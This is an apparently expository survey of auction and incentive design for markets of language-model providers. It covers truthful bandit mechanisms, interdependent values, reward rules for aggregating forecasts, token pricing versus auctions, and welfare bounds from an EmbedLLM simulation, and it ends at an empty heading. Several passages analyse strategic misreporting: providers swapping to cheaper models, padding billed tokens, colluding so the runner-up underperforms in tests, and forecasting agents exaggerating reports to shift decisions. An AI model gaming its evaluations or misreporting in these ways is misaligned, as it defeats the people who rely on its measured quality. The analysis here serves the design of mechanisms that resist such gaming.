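A platform can learn how good models are from their results instead of asking them. It then faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the result of the option it chose. Trying a weaker-looking model sacrifices some welfare now but may reveal that it is better than it looked.

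*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies this problem for search advertising. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows how often users will click on its ad. The advertisers bid once, the platform shows one ad in each of T rounds, and the advertisers pay at the end. Regret is the welfare lost compared with always showing the best ad. If bids are honest, good bandit algorithms keep regret to order √T. With two advertisers, any deterministic truthful mechanism has a worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), under mild technical conditions. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of at least 10,000 instead of 1,000.

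The difficulty comes from the payments, because Myerson's formula requires the platform to know how many clicks an advertiser would have received with each lower bid. Suppose if A had bid less, the platform would have shown B's ad in round 10, and a click on it would have changed who appeared in later rounds. The platform never showed B's ad in round 10, so it doesn't know whether a user would have clicked, and it can't calculate A's payment. A deterministic mechanism can avoid this problem only by ignoring the bids in every round whose result can affect later choices.

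The platform therefore has to keep learning separate from using what it has learned. It can try the ads in turn for n rounds, which loses welfare of order n, and then choose a winner for the rest of the T rounds. After n rounds its estimates are off by about 1/√n, so choosing the wrong winner can lose about T/√n in total. The two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3), so regret is also of order T^(2/3).

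Babaioff and colleagues define truthfulness strictly: honesty must be best for every possible pattern of clicks. For more than two advertisers, their lower bound needs an extra condition on how one advertiser's bid affects the others. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) notes that Devanur and Kakade reached similar results on payments, but measured regret in the search engine's revenue instead of welfare.

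A mechanism can avoid this cost by using randomness, if honesty only has to be best on average. Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, adapt an earlier method of this kind to a user who buys answers from language model providers. Each provider reports its cost, and the user learns how well each one handles different types of query. With a small probability μ, the mechanism replaces a provider's reported cost b with a random number between b and the highest possible cost, c. It then pays the provider:

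b × queries served + (c − b)/μ × queries served

Without a replacement, the provider receives only the first term. The second term makes up for the missing observations. Myerson's formula requires the total number of queries the provider would have served at every cost between b and c. The mechanism runs the auction at one random cost in this range and scales up the result, which gives the right payment on average.

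The payments can be extreme. If b is 0.20, c is 1 and μ is 1%, a provider with a replaced bid receives an extra 80 for every query it serves. The user collects and adjusts the bids only once, so a single draw decides whether a provider gets this extra payment throughout the whole series of queries. A larger μ makes the payments less extreme but changes the allocation more often.

Patra and colleagues prove that regret is of order √T, though it also grows with the square of the number of providers. Simulations with four artificial providers matched the √T pattern. Regret here measures the user's lost benefit, which isn't the same as lost welfare. To keep prices down, the user treats each provider as more expensive than it is. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the user doubles them. A provider whose answer is worth 0.90 and costs 0.50 then gets no work, although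 it would have created a surplus of 0.40.

### Providers that are still learning their costs

The design by Patra and colleagues requires providers to know their costs, which is a strong assumption given how badly models predict their own token use. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) drops this assumption. In its design, a provider bids the average cost of the queries it has served so far, while the platform learns from scored answers which providers meet a minimum quality.

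The platform starts by sending one query to each provider. After that, it excludes a provider only when the scores give strong evidence that its quality is too low. If any remaining provider has served too few queries, the platform sends it a query and pays it the maximum possible cost. Otherwise, the provider with the lowest bid wins, after an adjustment that favors providers with shorter track records. The winner receives the highest amount it could have bid and still won, up to the maximum cost.

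Rontogiannis and colleagues show that bidding its current cost estimate gives a provider the best worst-case outcome. The provider doesn't know how many queries will follow, so it has to allow for the possibility that the current one is the last, in which case the auction is an ordinary second-price auction. Bidding the estimate isn't a dominant strategy, though, because winning a query gives the provider information about its costs and changes its later payments. A provider that expected thousands more queries might reasonably bid differently.

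If providers follow this strategy, the cheapest qualified provider eventually serves almost every query, and the average price approaches the cost of the second-cheapest. With the best settings, the gap shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/3).

Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated 70,000 queries using recorded answers from small Llama and Qwen models. They estimated costs by assuming that list prices include a 25% markup. In the last pass through each benchmark, at least 96% of the queries went to the cheapest qualified provider. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cheapest qualified provider became the most used one only after about 30,000 queries, partly because the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude a cheap model that was only 3.7 percentage points below the quality threshold.

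Competition didn't always lower the price. On GPQA, the second-cheapest provider had costs close to the winner's, and users paid 10% more than the winner's cost, or 12% less than its list price. On GSM8K, the next qualified provider was much more expensive, and users paid 71% more than the winner's cost, or 37% more than its list price.

### Providers that cut corners

The learning platforms described so far are designed for providers whose quality stays the same. But a provider could use a good model during testing and then switch to a cheaper one. A threshold encourages this because quality above it earns nothing extra. A provider that charges by the token can also pad its answers.

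In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a user who sends T queries to providers that may do both. The user sees the quality of each answer and the number of tokens billed, but not which model produced the answer. A provider counts as fully honest only if it spends everything it charges on producing the answer, so a fully honest provider makes no profit.

Cao and colleagues prove that no approximately truthful mechanism can guarantee the user the benefit the best provider would deliver if honest, or even any fixed fraction of that provider's lead over the second-best. The best provider only has to beat its closest rival to keep the user's business, and the user can't tell how much better the provider could have done.

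Their mechanism guarantees roughly the benefit of the second-best provider:

1. The user tests each provider on a batch of queries.

2. The provider that gave the most benefit gets most of the remaining queries, and the user tells it how much benefit the runner-up gave.

3. The user drops this provider if its average benefit falls clearly below the runner-up's level.

4. At the end, every provider gets some queries that the user doesn't check. The number depends on its test results, and the chosen provider gets an extra batch if the user didn't drop it.

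Providers will use their cheapest model for the unchecked queries and bill the maximum length. The user accepts this because these queries replace cash rewards. The mechanism sets their number so that each provider gains most by being honest during the tests. For the main batch, the chosen provider does best by saving money and padding its answers until the user's benefit drops to the runner-up's level.

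The shortfall from the second-best benefit is of order T^(1−ε) log T + T^(2ε), where the user chooses ε between 0 and 1/2. Longer tests give better estimates but require more unchecked queries. Setting ε to 1/3 makes the total about T^(2/3), apart from the logarithm.

Cao and colleagues simulated a million queries about network-flow problems, with three providers that each had three models. The strongest provider, whose best model was GPT-5, earned more from the recommended strategy than from any of the five alternatives tested. The user's benefit from that provider averaged about 611,000 under the recommended strategy and 808,000 when the provider was fully honest. The recommended strategy still includes padding and model swaps, so the mechanism limits dishonesty but doesn't eliminate it.

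The guarantee also depends on the providers competing. If the two best providers cooperated, the runner-up could deliberately do badly in the tests, and the winner would only have to match that lower standard for most of the million queries.

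## Reports about a shared unknown

Models trained on overlapping data often share the same uncertainty about a prompt. If model A has a high estimate of its own success and model B has a low one, A should lower its estimate after seeing B's, because B's may reflect a difficulty that A missed. This makes their values interdependent. Trivedi and colleagues make the weaker assumption that values are private but correlated through the prompt's difficulty. A could then use B's estimate to predict B's bid, but not to improve its estimate of its own value.

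### The winner's curse

Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values*, credit the standard model of interdependent values to a 1982 paper by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. In this model, each agent receives a signal, a private piece of information expressed as a number, and each agent's value depends on everyone's signals.

Suppose a prompt is worth the same to models A and B, and its value is the average of their two signals. Each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If A's signal is 0.40, its best estimate of the value is (0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.45. Suppose both models bid their best estimates in a second-price auction. A then wins only if B's signal is below 0.40. If B's signal is 0.20, B bids 0.35, and A pays 0.35 for a prompt worth 0.30. A loses 0.05 whenever it wins with a signal of 0.40.

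This is the winner's curse. A's estimate is correct on average over all prompts, but too high on the prompts it wins, because winning means B's signal was low. Calibration protected the winner when values were private, but it doesn't when the value is shared. The problem grows with the number of bidders. If the value is the average of all the signals, a model with a signal of 0.80 and one rival should lower its estimate from 0.65 to 0.60 when it learns it has the highest signal. With nine rivals, it should lower its estimate from 0.53 to 0.44.

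To avoid the curse, A can bid what the prompt would be worth if B had the same signal, which in this example is A's own signal. If B does the same, A wins exactly when B's signal is lower, and pays less than the prompt is worth. These bids form an equilibrium, but they aren't dominant strategies. If B bid only half its signal, the price would always be below the prompt's value, so A should bid at least 0.50 and win every time, whatever its own signal. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* makes the more basic point that bidders can't follow the advice to bid their own values, because they don't know them.

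### Why VCG loses its dominant strategy

The platform could ask for signals instead of values and calculate the values itself. Suppose each model's value is its own signal plus half of the other's. If A's signal is 0.60 and B's is 0.40, their values are 0.80 and 0.70. VCG gives the prompt to A and charges it 0.70, the value B would have received.

But B's value now depends on A's signal. If A reports 0.45, the platform calculates values of 0.65 for A and 0.625 for B. A still wins, and its payment falls to 0.625. The proof that Groves payments are truthful assumes that an agent can affect the others' reported values only by changing the outcome, but here A's report changes B's calculated value directly.

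The generalized Vickrey auction fixes this by finding the lowest signal with which A would still have won and charging A what the prompt would be worth to it with that signal. In the example, A needs a signal of 0.40 to tie with B, so it pays 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 whatever winning signal it reports. If B is honest, A can't do better than report honestly.

But if B lies, honesty can cost A money. Suppose B's signal is 0 but it reports 0.50. A honestly reports 0.60, wins, and pays 0.75 for a prompt worth 0.60. Honest reporting is therefore only an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent whatever signals the others have, as long as the others report honestly. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, cite a proof by Williams and Radner that efficient, dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms do not generally exist when values are interdependent.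 Chung and Ely (2019) add that the generalized mechanism usually has a great many other ex-post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

### One signal per agent

Ordinary second-price auctions can fail even at equilibrium. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, give an example with three bidders, whose signals are s₁, s₂ and s₃:

first bidder's value = s₁ + s₂/2 + s₃/4

second bidder's value = s₂ + s₁/4 + s₃/2

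third bidder's value = s₃

If s₁ and s₂ are both 1, the first bidder should win when s₃ is slightly below 1 and the second when it is slightly above. Neither bidder can see s₃, so their bids can't depend on it, and the auction can't always choose correctly between them.

Dasgupta and Maskin solve this with contingent bids, in which each agent states what it would pay given each possible combination of its rivals' values. In the example with signals of 0.60 and 0.40, A would bid 0.45 plus half of B's value, and B would bid 0.30 plus half of A's value. The only values that fit both bids are 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, so A wins. The agents need to know how signals translate into values, but the platform doesn't.

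Efficiency also requires a single-crossing condition. When two agents tie for the highest value, a change in one agent's signal must affect its own value more than the other's. Mezzetti's *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2003) adapts an example from Dasgupta and Maskin that violates this condition. Two companies want the right to drill for oil, and only the first knows how much there is, θ, which lies between 0 and 2. The right is worth 2θ to the first and 4θ − 2 to the second, so the first should get it if θ is below 1 and the second if θ is above 1.

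Suppose the platform pays the first company a bonus for reporting a high θ and giving up the right. When θ is 0.5, the right is worth 1 to the company, so the bonus must be at most 1 or the company will exaggerate θ. When θ is 1.5, the right is worth 3 to it, so the bonus must be at least 3 or the company will understate θ. No bonus satisfies both conditions. A prompt market would have the same problem if a cheap model were good at spotting valuable prompts that a stronger model could make better use of.

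### Several signals per agent

A model may have several relevant pieces of information, such as how hard a prompt is and how much computation it will need. In another of Mezzetti's examples, the first company knows the quantity of oil, q, and its own fixed cost, c. The right is worth 2q − c to the first company and q to its rival, so the first company should win whenever q is greater than c.

| q | c | Worth to first company | Worth to rival | Efficient winner |
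|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | First company |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Rival |

The right is worth 1.2 to the first company in both rows, so the company has the same preferences in both, but the efficient winner differs. The platform could set payments that leave the company indifferent at a value of 1.2, so it has no reason to lie in either row. But the same conflict occurs at 1.4 and many other values, and one set of payments can't make the company indifferent at all of them.

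Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when agents have independent signals with several dimensions. Even for honesty to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of an efficient mechanism, changes in an agent's signals must affect its own choice between outcomes in the same proportions as they affect the socially best choice. This condition holds when values are private and in certain symmetric cases, but a small change to the values would usually break it. The result holds even if the platform can pay unlimited subsidies.

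Their proof requires independent signals, which models trained on overlapping data are unlikely to have. Correlation can help the platform by letting it check one model's report against the others'. *Efficient Auction Mechanisms with Interdependent Valuations and Multidimensional Signals* shows that a Vickrey auction with extra payments to the bidders can then be efficient under very general conditions. These payments can be very small if each agent adds little to what the others already know. *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* proposes first collecting the information that affects several agents' values and showing it to everyone. Values are then private, and the platform can run VCG.

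### Payments after the values are known

Mezzetti avoids the impossibility result by delaying some of the payments until the winner has seen what the item is worth. In the example with one signal, the mechanism works as follows:

1. The first company reports θ. If the report is below 1, it gets the drilling right and pays nothing.

2. If the report is above 1, the second company gets the right, drills, and reports what the right turned out to be worth.

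3. The platform pays this amount to the first company. It charges the second company the amount predicted by the first company's report.

The first company earns 2θ if it keeps the right and 4θ − 2 if it gives it up. It prefers the option that earns more, which is also the efficient one. If everyone is honest, the platform's payments balance.

The second company's payment doesn't depend on the value it reports, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. If it always reported a very high value, the first company would always claim to have found a lot of oil. Truth-telling in Mezzetti's mechanism is therefore an ex-post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, and there may be other equilibria. A prompt market could measure the winner's results and costs directly instead of relying on its report, but that brings back the problem of noisy evaluators.

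Mezzetti's mechanism may also fail to attract participants. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of trade between two agents in which the mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both want to take part.

### The price of anarchy with interdependent values

Even when honesty is an efficient equilibrium, worse equilibria may exist. With private values, a first-price auction for one item guarantees 63% of the optimal welfare for any number of agents. But with interdependent values, Eden and colleagues show that any auction giving the item to the agent with the highest reported value can have equilibria whose share of the optimal welfare shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows.

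In their example, ten models each have a signal of 1. The first model's value for the prompt is the sum of all ten signals, or 10. The second's is twice its own signal, plus a tiny amount that breaks ties in its favor. Each of the other eight values the prompt only at its own signal, so it can never win and loses nothing by reporting zero. When all eight do so, the platform calculates a value of 2 for the first model and slightly more for the second. The second model wins, and welfare is about 2 out of a possible 10.

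The loss is this large because the eight signals strongly affect the first model's value but not the second's. Eden and colleagues measure this difference with a number γ, such that an agent's signal affects one rival's value at most γ times as much as another's. If single crossing holds and nobody reports a signal above its true one, the generalized Vickrey auction guarantees 1/γ of the optimal welfare, which the paper states as the inverse ratio, γ. This bound is tight and holds even if signals are correlated.

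When γ is 1, every such equilibrium is fully efficient. γ is 1, for example, in a market where each agent's value is its own signal plus a fixed share of everyone else's signals. Information about a prompt's difficulty may come close to this case if it changes every model's chance of success by a similar amount.

Selling many items at once can be inefficient when information about their values is spread too widely among the agents. Eden and colleagues consider n agents and n² items, where each item is worth the same to everyone but each agent knows only part of its value. If the items are sold in separate auctions and agents don't overbid, even the best equilibrium achieves a share of the optimum that falls roughly as 1/log n. The agents together know which items are most valuable, but they can't coordinate their bids on them.

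### Averaging probability reports

A platform may want the models' combined forecast instead of a single winner, for example to decide whether network traffic is an attack. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that the reward rule can ruin such a forecast even if every model is calibrated. In the main setup, each model reports the probability of an event, and a coordinator averages the reports and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. Wang compares two rewards:

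- The Brier reward depends only on the model's own report, and is higher the lower its Brier score.
- The VCG reward is a difference reward: the amount by which a model's report reduces the coordinator's loss.

Wang's main simulation uses five models whose beliefs have a correlation of 0.5. The event happens 30% of the time, and the alarm threshold is also 0.3. Under the Brier reward, the share of events that the coordinator misses rises from 2.8% with honest reports to 20.3% with the reports that Wang calls optimal. Wang calls the ratio of these figures, 7.25, the price of anarchy, and reports a ratio of 1.00 for VCG. This ratio differs from the usual price of anarchy because its benchmark is honest reporting, which may not be optimal.

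The theorem behind the Brier result has contradictory assumptions. It takes two models with calibrated beliefs b₁ and b₂, and assumes that the true probability of the event is their average. The first model's optimal report is the probability of the event given b₁, which is the average of b₁ and the expected value of b₂ given b₁. But if the first model is calibrated, this probability must equal b₁, so the expected value of b₂ given b₁ is also b₁. The same argument applies in the other direction. Writing E for an average over all cases, this gives:

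E[b₁b₂] = E[b₁²] and E[b₁b₂] = E[b₂²]

E[(b₁ − b₂)²] = E[b₁²] + E[b₂²] − 2E[b₁b₂] = 0

The two beliefs must therefore always be identical. Both models then do best by reporting them honestly, and the average is correct.

The size of the reported bias is also hard to explain. Wang finds that reports in the main simulation are 0.375 too low on average. But each optimal report is the probability of the event given what the model knows, and these probabilities average to the event's frequency, 0.30. If beliefs also average 0.30, as Wang's model implies, the average bias must be zero. A bias of −0.375 would put the average report at −0.075, but a probability can't be negative.

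Wang's formula, which is a conjecture for more than two models, predicts a shift of only 0.027. The simulated bias is also almost as large (−0.353) when beliefs are uncorrelated, although in the theorem the bias comes from correlation. One possible explanation is that the simulated beliefs averaged about 0.675 for an event that happened 30% of the time, so the Brier reward was correcting overconfident beliefs. This would also explain why honest reports missed so few events, since inflated beliefs would nearly always set off the alarm.

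### Is honesty dominant under Wang's VCG reward?

Wang argues in a proof that a model rewarded for the coordinator's success should always report honestly, because honest reports make the combined forecast accurate. This conclusion doesn't follow when the coordinator simply averages the reports.

Suppose A believes the probability of an attack is 0.50, and B is a broken detector that always reports 0.05. If A reports honestly, the average is 0.275, below the threshold of 0.3, so the coordinator raises no alarm. If A reports 0.70, the average is 0.375 and the coordinator raises the alarm. In Wang's experiments, a missed attack carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 5 without the alarm and 0.5 with it, so A gains 4.5 by exaggerating. As with VCG payments based on a faulty allocation algorithm, A benefits from lying because the lie corrects a bad decision.

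The VCG ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that honesty is dominant, because Wang calculates it by assuming that every model reports honestly. When the simulated models adjust their reports to each other over 20 rounds, the ratio is between about 6 and 9 for correlated beliefs. Wang attributes the higher ratio to models that haven't finished adjusting. But if honesty were dominant, it would be a best response from the first round, and a model would choose a different report only if that report did equally well.

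The ratios also vary widely between experiments. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the Brier ratio ranges from 0.25 to 32. A third reward, which models receive for agreeing with each other, has a ratio of 1.0 throughout, lower than VCG's in the 20-round simulations. It isn't a good alternative, because the models could all get the maximum reward by reporting the same meaningless number.

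### Results on real data

Wang also tested ways of combining forecasts on two network-intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and one of credit card fraud. Five conventional classifiers each saw a random 60% of the features. The table gives the share of attacks or frauds that each method missed:

| Method | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | Credit card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.9% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
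| Brier | 1.0% | 4.3% | 16.1% |
| Majority vote | 1.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Best single classifier | 0.9% | 3.7% | 15.6% |

The classifiers' forecasts had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and Wang concludes from this that 7.25 underestimates the problem in practice. But the methods had nearly equal results, with nothing close to a sevenfold difference. The classifiers also didn't respond to the rewards, so these tests compare ways of weighting forecasts, not incentives.

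Wang tested such weights by combining four conventional classifiers with four versions of DeepSeek V4-Pro, each using a different prompt. The method gave 40% of the weight to one DeepSeek version that was the second-weakest of the eight on its own, apparently because it made different mistakes from the classifiers. The combination missed 29.6% of attacks, compared with 34.5% for the most accurate classifier, but it raised more false alarms and was slightly less accurate overall (77.3% against 78.9%).

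### Using the reports better

Wang is right that calibrated models can produce a miscalibrated average, but this doesn't require strategic behavior. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time, and two calibrated models both report 0.50. Each model's evidence has multiplied the initial odds of 3 to 7 by 7/3, making them even. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the coordinator should apply this factor twice, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.70, while the average is 0.50. If both models relied on the same evidence, 0.50 would be correct. The coordinator needs to know how much their evidence overlaps, which it can't tell from the two reports.

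Suppose the coordinator does know this, and always makes the best decision for the information reported. Shared rewards then make honesty an equilibrium. If all the other models are honest, an honest report from A already leads to the best decision for their combined information, so A can't gain by lying. Honesty still isn't dominant, because A may gain by offsetting another model's false report.

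Using models' past results can reduce the influence of such reports. In one of Wang's tests on NSL-KDD, half of ten models always reported a probability of 0.01. Weighting reports by each model's past contribution missed 1.6% of attacks, while taking the median report missed 26.8%. When six of the ten models always reported 0.01, every method missed all the attacks.

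## How much welfare markets of AI agents lose

Most providers of language models post a price per token instead of bidding for prompts. Users choose among the providers, and a provider earns more when its model produces more tokens. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) calculate how much welfare this arrangement loses. They study test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to answer a prompt, for example by reasoning at length or by generating several answers and keeping the best one.

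### Why paying by the token wastes computation

In the introductory example, two providers can each run a model with low or high compute. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% more than their costs.

| Provider and compute | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit if chosen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
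| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The user chooses the first provider whichever compute level it uses, because the second offers a gain of at most $0.38. The first provider therefore uses high compute, which quadruples its profit. The extra computation costs $0.75 but adds only $0.40 to the answer's value, so welfare is $0.80 instead of the possible $1.15, a ratio of about 0.70.

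Competition limits the waste but doesn't eliminate it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if users always take the best offer, the provider that can make the best offer serves all of them at equilibrium. That provider uses as much compute as it can while still offering users more than any rival could.

The paper measures the loss by simulating nine providers, each with a small Llama or Qwen model, competing to answer the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A provider could generate between 1 and 64 answers to each question, and a separate scoring model picked the best. Token prices came from public listings, and a correct answer was worth $0.008 to the user. (The paper describes $0.008 as the value of one percentage point of accuracy, but its totals fit only if it is the value of a correct answer.) The providers took turns adjusting their compute until none could gain by changing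 it again. The price of anarchy was then 0.84, a welfare loss of 16%. The paper reports the inverse ratio, 1.19.

With three reasoning models, the loss was only 0.6%, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The researchers couldn't set the models' reasoning effort directly, so they sorted the answers to each question into five groups by length. They discarded answers longer than 2,048 tokens and answers with almost no reasoning, which together made up about 41% of the total. Most of the waste would probably occur in very long answers.

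### An auction that rewards the right amount of compute

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction:

1. The user gives the platform some typical queries.

2. Each provider chooses a compute level and bids a quality, expressed in money, and a price.

3. The platform picks the provider that offers the most quality minus price.

4. The user pays the winner its quality minus the runner-up's offer.

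In the example, suppose both providers bid their costs as prices. The first provider offers $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15 with low compute, and the second offers $0.50. The first wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. With high compute it would receive $1.30 but make a profit of only $0.30. The winner's profit always equals the welfare it creates minus the runner-up's offer, so choosing the compute level that maximizes welfare and bidding its cost as the price is a dominant strategy.

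The user gains $0.50 in this auction, slightly less than the $0.55 under token pricing, because the second provider is a weak competitor. In the simulation with nine providers, users did better. The figures here are per thousand queries:

| | Token pricing | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per query | 16 | 2 |
| Users' gain | $5.50 | $7.10 |
| Price | $1.20 | $0.32 |
| Providers' profit | $0.25 | $0.18 |
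| Welfare | $5.80 | $7.30 |

Replacing token pricing with the auction raises welfare by about 25%, more than expected from the price of anarchy of 0.84. That ratio compares token pricing with a market where providers choose better compute levels but users still sometimes pick the wrong provider. The auction also corrects the users' choices, and token pricing achieves about 79% of the auction's welfare.

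A provider could exaggerate its quality to win, so the platform needs to check the answers. In an extended version of the auction, the platform evaluates a sample of the winner's answers and uses the measured quality to calculate the payment. Reporting quality honestly is then a dominant strategy if the measurement is right on average. This is much like the payment by results that Porter and colleagues designed.

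### Competitive floors

The prompt market that Trivedi and colleagues analyze also discourages wasted computation. The agent that wins the first-price auction pays its own running costs and earns a reward for quality, so it gains from using more compute only if the expected reward rises by more than the cost. Welfare can still fall because agents shade their bids.

The general guarantee for that auction is 63% of optimal welfare. Trivedi and colleagues expect prompt markets to do better, because several models are often nearly as good as the best one. One reason is that developers commonly train cheaper models to imitate stronger ones.

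They express this as a competitive floor. Let M be the expected value of the prompt to the best model, which is also the expected optimal welfare. A market has a competitive floor at a fraction a of M if at least m agents value the prompt at a × M or more, with probability at least 1 − ε. In the simplest case, two agents always reach the floor, so m is 2 and ε is 0. Every equilibrium then satisfies:

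expected welfare / expected optimal welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e) + a/e

The proof has three steps. Let c = a × M be the floor.

1. The winning bid never falls below c. Suppose c is 0.80, two agents value the prompt at exactly 0.80, and the lowest winning bids are around 0.60. In those cases either agent could win for certain by bidding 0.61, for a profit of 0.19. At present only one of them can win, so together they earn at most 0.20. The profits available from bidding 0.61 add up to 0.38, so at least one agent would gain by switching. Higher values only strengthen the argument.

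2. An agent with value v above c can bid c plus a random amount, drawn as in the earlier proof of the 63% bound but with v − c in place of v. Since the price is at least c, the same reasoning gives:

   expected total profit ≥ (1 − 1/e)(M − c) − (expected price − c)

3. Welfare is total profit plus the price, so adding the expected price to both sides gives:

   expected welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e)(M − c) + c = (1 − 1/e)M + c/e

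Dividing by M gives the bound. The auction keeps all of the welfare up to the floor and at least 63% of the welfare above it. The guarantee is about 82% when a is 0.5 and about 96% when a is 0.9.

### When the floor sometimes fails

On an unusual prompt, only one model may be any good. Its rivals' values are private, so a strong agent can't tell when it lacks a serious competitor. It may therefore shade its bid even when it has one. The guarantee becomes:

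expected welfare / expected optimal welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e) + a × max(0, 1/e − S)

S = [ε^(m−1) × (m − (m−1)ε)]^(1/m)

The penalty S limits how far the price can fall short of the floor on average, as a fraction of the floor. With a = 0.9, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Agents that reach the floor | Never fails | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 63% |
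| 4 | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| 16 | 96% | 95% | 84% |

With only two competitive agents, a failure rate of 1% reduces the guarantee by about 13 percentage points, and a floor that fails more than 7% of the time gives no better guarantee than the general 63%. Failures reduce the guarantee much less when there are more competitive agents.

A single floor for all prompts is too demanding, because every model may fall below it on hard prompts. Agents can see the prompt before they bid, so Trivedi and colleagues also apply the bound to each kind of prompt separately, using the expected best value for that kind, and average the results.

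Specialists can create a floor even if no model is good at everything. Suppose each of 100 models has any given capability with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. On average, 13.4 of them can handle a prompt that requires nine capabilities, and the chance that fewer than eight can is about 3%. If at most 3% of prompts require more than nine capabilities, and every model that can handle a prompt values it at 1, the guarantee is about 89%.

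### Nearly independent values

A hard prompt lowers every model's value, so the models' values are correlated across prompts. Once agents account for the prompt's difficulty, the remaining differences between models may be almost independent. For fully independent values, the guarantee is 86.5% of the optimal welfare.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that this guarantee weakens gradually as values depart from independence. They measure the departure by the total variation distance, τ. This is the largest gap, over all possible events, between an event's actual probability and the probability it would have if the values were independent. For a given prompt:

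expected welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e²) × expected optimal welfare − v̄ × η(τ)

Here v̄ is the highest possible value, and η(τ) approaches zero as τ does.

The proof keeps the agents' equilibrium strategies but evaluates them as if values were independent. This changes the expected profit from any strategy by at most v̄τ, so no agent could gain more than 2v̄τ by switching strategies. Trivedi and colleagues then show that, with independent values and a fixed number of agents, any shortfall in welfare below the 86.5% guarantee shrinks to zero as these possible gains do. The argument doesn't give a formula for η. Under extra smoothness conditions, the additional loss is at most proportional to τ.

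They also looked for near-independence in EmbedLLM. On average, a prompt's text explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and another model's value explained 50%. Using both explained only 5 percentage points more than the text alone.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. Under Trivedi and colleagues' approximation for normally distributed values, 5 points corresponds to a remaining correlation of about 0.4 between two models. For ten such models, the approximation gives an upper limit on τ above 1, which is uninformative because τ can't exceed 1. Their method of estimating values by averaging over similar prompts also favors the text as a predictor.

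### The EmbedLLM simulation

Trivedi and colleagues simulated a market with 110 of the 112 models in EmbedLLM, leaving out two of unknown size. They estimated a model's chance of success on a prompt from its results on the 16 most similar prompts. The model's value for the prompt was this estimate minus a cost proportional to its number of parameters, which was 0.0325 for a model with 32 billion. They grouped the prompts into 20 clusters. Each agent had access to a prompt's cluster, its own value, and the distribution of its rivals' values and bids in that cluster.

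The search for an approximate equilibrium started with honest bids and repeatedly moved each agent's bids towards its most profitable reply. A second search was for an adversarial equilibrium, in which each agent considered only replies that earned at least 95% of its highest possible profit and chose the one that reduced welfare most. The table gives welfare as a share of the optimum. For each rule, the worst cluster is the one where that rule produced the lowest share.

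| Rule | All prompts | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The competitive-floor bound guaranteed 79.9% for this market, so it was correct but very cautious.

The auction did better than the fixed rules because a specialist could outbid a cluster's leader on the prompts where the leader was weak. However, the auction also used better information, since the agents had an estimate for each prompt and the fixed rules used only averages. A platform with the same estimates could have reached 100% without an auction. The case for bidding therefore depends on agents having information about their own performance that the platform can't easily get.

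Smaller markets were also efficient. In the vast majority of randomly chosen groups of two, five or ten models, welfare at a typical equilibrium was above 95% of the optimum. To see what causes the remaining loss, Trivedi and colleagues compared four groups of four models with nearly the same optimal welfare. The losses in the last column are for adversarial equilibria:

| Group | Gap between best and second-best value | Winner's average shading | Largest loss the bound allows | Loss |
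|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Four diverse generalists | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

In the last group, the generalist Yi-34B-Chat often had no close rival, so it could bid far below its value and would sometimes lose a prompt it should have won. A second strong model prevented most of the welfare loss, even when the other two were weak.

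### What the simulation takes for granted

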